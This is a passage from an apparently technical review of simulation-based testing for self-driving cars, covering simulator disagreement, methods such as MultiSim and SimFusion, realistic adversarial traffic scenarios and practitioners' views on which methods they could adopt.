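These experiments allowed 1,024 tests per generation, while a ten-hour driving search with two-minute simulations can run only 300 in total. Fixed sampling would use up those 300 on nine roads. Extract-ME's rule would use 75 for reruns and leave 225 for new roads.

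Averaging can also hide dangerous failures. Road G looks safe by its average fitness of 0.2 or its median of 0.4, but the car leaves its lane there in one run out of five. It would be better to store the failure rate. If a search ends with 15 failing cells, rerunning each elite five times takes 2.5 hours. G would fail in most of its five reruns only 6% of the time, so the reruns would usually distinguish G from H. Measuring G's failure rate precisely takes far longer, since two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 51%.

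### Failures that only one simulator reproduces

Even a failure that recurs in every run may come from the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) shows a 70-metre road with three bends on which a lane-keeping network stays in its lane in the Udacity simulator but leaves it in the BeamNG and Donkey simulators.

One response is to trust only failures on which simulators agree. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, call two simulators used in this way digital siblings. Their method builds on DeepHyperion's feature maps:

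1. It trains or fine-tunes the lane-keeping network to drive in both simulators, here Udacity and BeamNG.
2. It runs DeepHyperion separately in each, which gives two maps.
3. It runs the roads from each map in the other simulator, so that both maps cover the same roads.
4. It merges the maps and reports a failure only where the simulators agree.

The researchers wanted to predict failures in a digital twin, a simulator that replicates one specific vehicle, in this case a 1:16-scale electric car. In tests of three lane-keeping networks, the map merged from two simulators predicted the twin's failures better than either simulator alone. Because the method requires both simulators to agree, it drops any failure that only one of them reproduces, even if the twin would reproduce it too.

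The network has to learn to drive in each of the sibling simulators, so it may fail in one but not the other because its training there was worse, rather than because their physics differ.

The digital siblings method compares results from its two simulators only after both searches have finished, so a search can spend hours breeding from a road that is dangerous in one simulator and harmless in the other. Sorokin and colleagues' tool, MultiSim, runs every road in two simulators during the search. It treats the fitness in each as a separate objective and also favours roads on which the two results are close. The researchers counted a failure as valid if it also occurred in the simulators not used to find it. By this measure, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, against 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a search in one simulator.

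The last figure means that more than half of the failures from an ordinary search did not carry over. Failure counts for tools tested in a single simulator may be inflated by a similar amount, though the share will vary with the simulator and driving system.

A test can be unrealistic even when results agree. If the curvatures given for the 70-metre road are per metre, its bends have radii of about 4, 5 and 13 metres, all smaller than the 14.3-metre radius that Riccio and Tonella took from highway guidelines.

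### SimFusion: when to trust a cheap simulator

Running every test in two detailed simulators roughly doubles the computing time. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) instead combines a detailed simulator with a simplified one, which gives the driving system the true positions of other road users and uses a simpler model of how vehicles move. The simplified simulators were 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the detailed ones. SimFusion first runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and trains a classifier to predict whether their pass/fail results will match. During the search, it uses the simplified simulator if the predicted probability of a match is above 0.8 and the detailed one otherwise.

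The researchers tested Autoware Mini, a small open-source driving stack, and FrenetiX, a motion planner. They report that the simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. The study's precision and recall figures instead give 62.3% for Autoware Mini and 78.5% for FrenetiX, so the labels are probably swapped in one place.

The overall agreement rates don't show how poorly the simulators agreed on failures. In each case, both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. The less detailed simulator detected at most about a quarter of the failures seen in the detailed one, and at most about a quarter of the failures it reported were confirmed there. If failures were rare, a simulator that never reported one would still agree with the detailed simulator most of the time.

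SimFusion nevertheless found the most failures. The table shows the average number of failures per run that the detailed simulator confirmed. The surrogate in the middle column predicts fitness values, as surrogates in earlier tools did.

| Scenario | Detailed simulator only | With surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini, pedestrian crossing | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Autoware Mini, car cutting in | 129 | 88 | 177 |
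| FrenetiX, lane change | 16 | 37 | 44 |

It is less clear why SimFusion found more failures. In the cut-in scenario, it ran slightly fewer tests than the search with only the detailed simulator (305 against 320), so the time it saved cannot explain the gain. Sorokin and colleagues also tried a version that chose between the simulators at random. SimFusion found 17% more failures than this version for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX. Random choice must therefore have found about twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone. They attribute the gains to the learned predictions, but most of the improvement seems to have come from mixing the simulators.

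For the pedestrian scenario, the paired runs used to train SimFusion's classifier took 7.4 hours. Spreading this time over the experiment's six searches raises the time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds. For a single three-hour search, it would be about 152 seconds, slightly worse than the 142 seconds for the detailed simulator alone. SimFusion is faster overall from the second search onwards, provided the classifier is still accurate.

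SimFusion also misses failures. The researchers took a sample of tests that had passed in the simpler simulator and ran them in the detailed one, where 20% failed for the pedestrian scenario and 16% for FrenetiX. An engineer can use SimFusion to find failures quickly, but a pass in the simpler simulator is weak evidence of safety.

### From a simulation to a physical car

All three methods compare one simulation with another. Biagiola and colleagues used a digital twin in place of the small physical car, so their result shows only how well findings from general simulators carry over to the twin. Whether those findings also hold for the small car depends on how closely the twin matches it. A full-size car differs from the small one in weight, tyres, speed and camera height.

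Autoware Mini and FrenetiX drive real vehicles, a Lexus at the University of Tartu and a Volkswagen van at the Technical University of Munich. But Sorokin and colleagues confirmed SimFusion's failures only in two simulators, CARLA and BeamNG.tech. A more direct test would replay some of these failures on a closed track, with a dummy in place of the pedestrian.

Large companies build digital twins of their own vehicles. Biagiola and colleagues give Waymo and Wayve as examples and note that a twin can take up to five years to develop. Smaller firms that test software for carmakers usually have to use general simulators.

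Some engineers consider the problem urgent. For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) collected 12 open questions about testing from practitioners at a large automotive company and asked five practitioners to rate them. How to validate a simulator and manage its differences from reality scored 4.2 out of 5, behind only two questions about end-to-end driving systems.

One study the same practitioners reviewed designed a patch for a simulated pedestrian's T-shirt that made a driving system behave dangerously. The practitioners had seen similar real problems in their own work, where clothing that blended into the background caused a system to miss pedestrians partly or completely. Their experience suggests that this general kind of failure happens outside simulation, but it doesn't show that the particular patch would cause one.

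### Implausible scenes and unavoidable crashes

Engineers could learn little from a test even if the simulator were perfectly accurate. All but one of the failing roads that DeepJanus found for its better network had curves tighter than highway guidelines allow. In tests with traffic, the more common problem is that another driver leaves the ego vehicle no way to avoid a crash.

*MARL-OT* (Liang and Zheng, 2025) uses rules intended to keep the other drivers realistic. It first trains several vehicles by reinforcement learning to surround the ego vehicle. Once a vehicle is in position, it follows a fixed pattern, such as changing into the ego vehicle's lane and then braking. The patterns come from US research on what happens just before crashes. Throughout, the other vehicles must stay on the road and must not hit anything. Liang and Zheng report a rate of safety violations up to 136.2% higher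 than with the best earlier technique.

MARL-OT's constraints exclude a driver who rams the ego vehicle, but they don't guarantee enough room to brake. Its cut-in pattern starts when the other car is ahead by no more than the width of a lane, typically about 3.5 metres. *Dynasto*'s safe-distance rule requires 9 metres if both cars travel at 20 metres per second, so many of MARL-OT's violations would probably be invalid under that rule.

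Song and colleagues described MARL-OT to practitioners, who judged the method rather than individual crashes and found it highly relevant because their company was moving towards tests in which traffic reacts to the ego vehicle. They were more doubtful about two other reinforcement-learning tools that reward violations of requirements, because these might produce unrealistic scenes, and about a tool that changes single pixels in ways a real camera might never record.

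The practitioners thought highly of CCTest, which uses braking distance and acceleration to calculate the hardest situation a car could still handle, then checks whether the driving system handles it. A failure therefore can't be blamed on the other driver. The practitioners also said that differences between versions of a driving system show most clearly near this limit.

A scenario based on a real crash can still be one that no driving system could pass. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) uses language models to turn US reports of crashes involving automated vehicles into simulated scenarios, but the models also rewrite the reports to suit the simulator. In one rewritten report, a car in a traffic circle closes the gap, brakes abruptly and drifts inward, leaving the automated vehicle too little time and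 space to avoid it.

### What engineers at one company use

Song and colleagues also asked which research methods the company could adopt. They searched for studies on the two highest-rated questions, both about end-to-end systems. They selected 17 of more than 1,300 studies and presented them to 21 practitioners. Sixteen of the 17 are about generating critical scenarios, eight by search and four by reinforcement learning.

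The practitioners already used methods similar to one search-based approach, which estimates how often a system fails by sampling increasingly dangerous versions of real traffic. They also thought EpiTESTER, a genetic algorithm that temporarily fixes less important variables, could help them manage their growing collection of scenarios. They generally preferred methods that start from real driving data or limit what other road users may do.

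The practitioners' objections were often about engineering. AutoFuzz, the evolutionary tool that scenoRITA's developers had used for comparison, seemed promising to them, but many of the company's scenarios were recordings that a search could not freely change. Other methods had too many stages to fit into existing tools. The practitioners also wanted a common framework for comparing methods in traffic, since the competitions between road generators provide one for empty roads.

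None of the review's 17 summaries mentions a feature map or an archive of elites. The closest is OSG, which searches several regions of the scenario space in parallel to find varied scenarios with a chosen level of risk. These summaries are weak evidence about the industry as a whole, because the review covered one company and selected only studies that explicitly address end-to-end systems.

Practitioners asked what coverage metrics they could use, a question they rated 3.2 out of 5, well below the validation of simulators. Feature maps are relevant here because they can show which combinations of features a search has tested. But the practitioners also wanted to know how much coverage is enough, and counting filled cells does not answer that.
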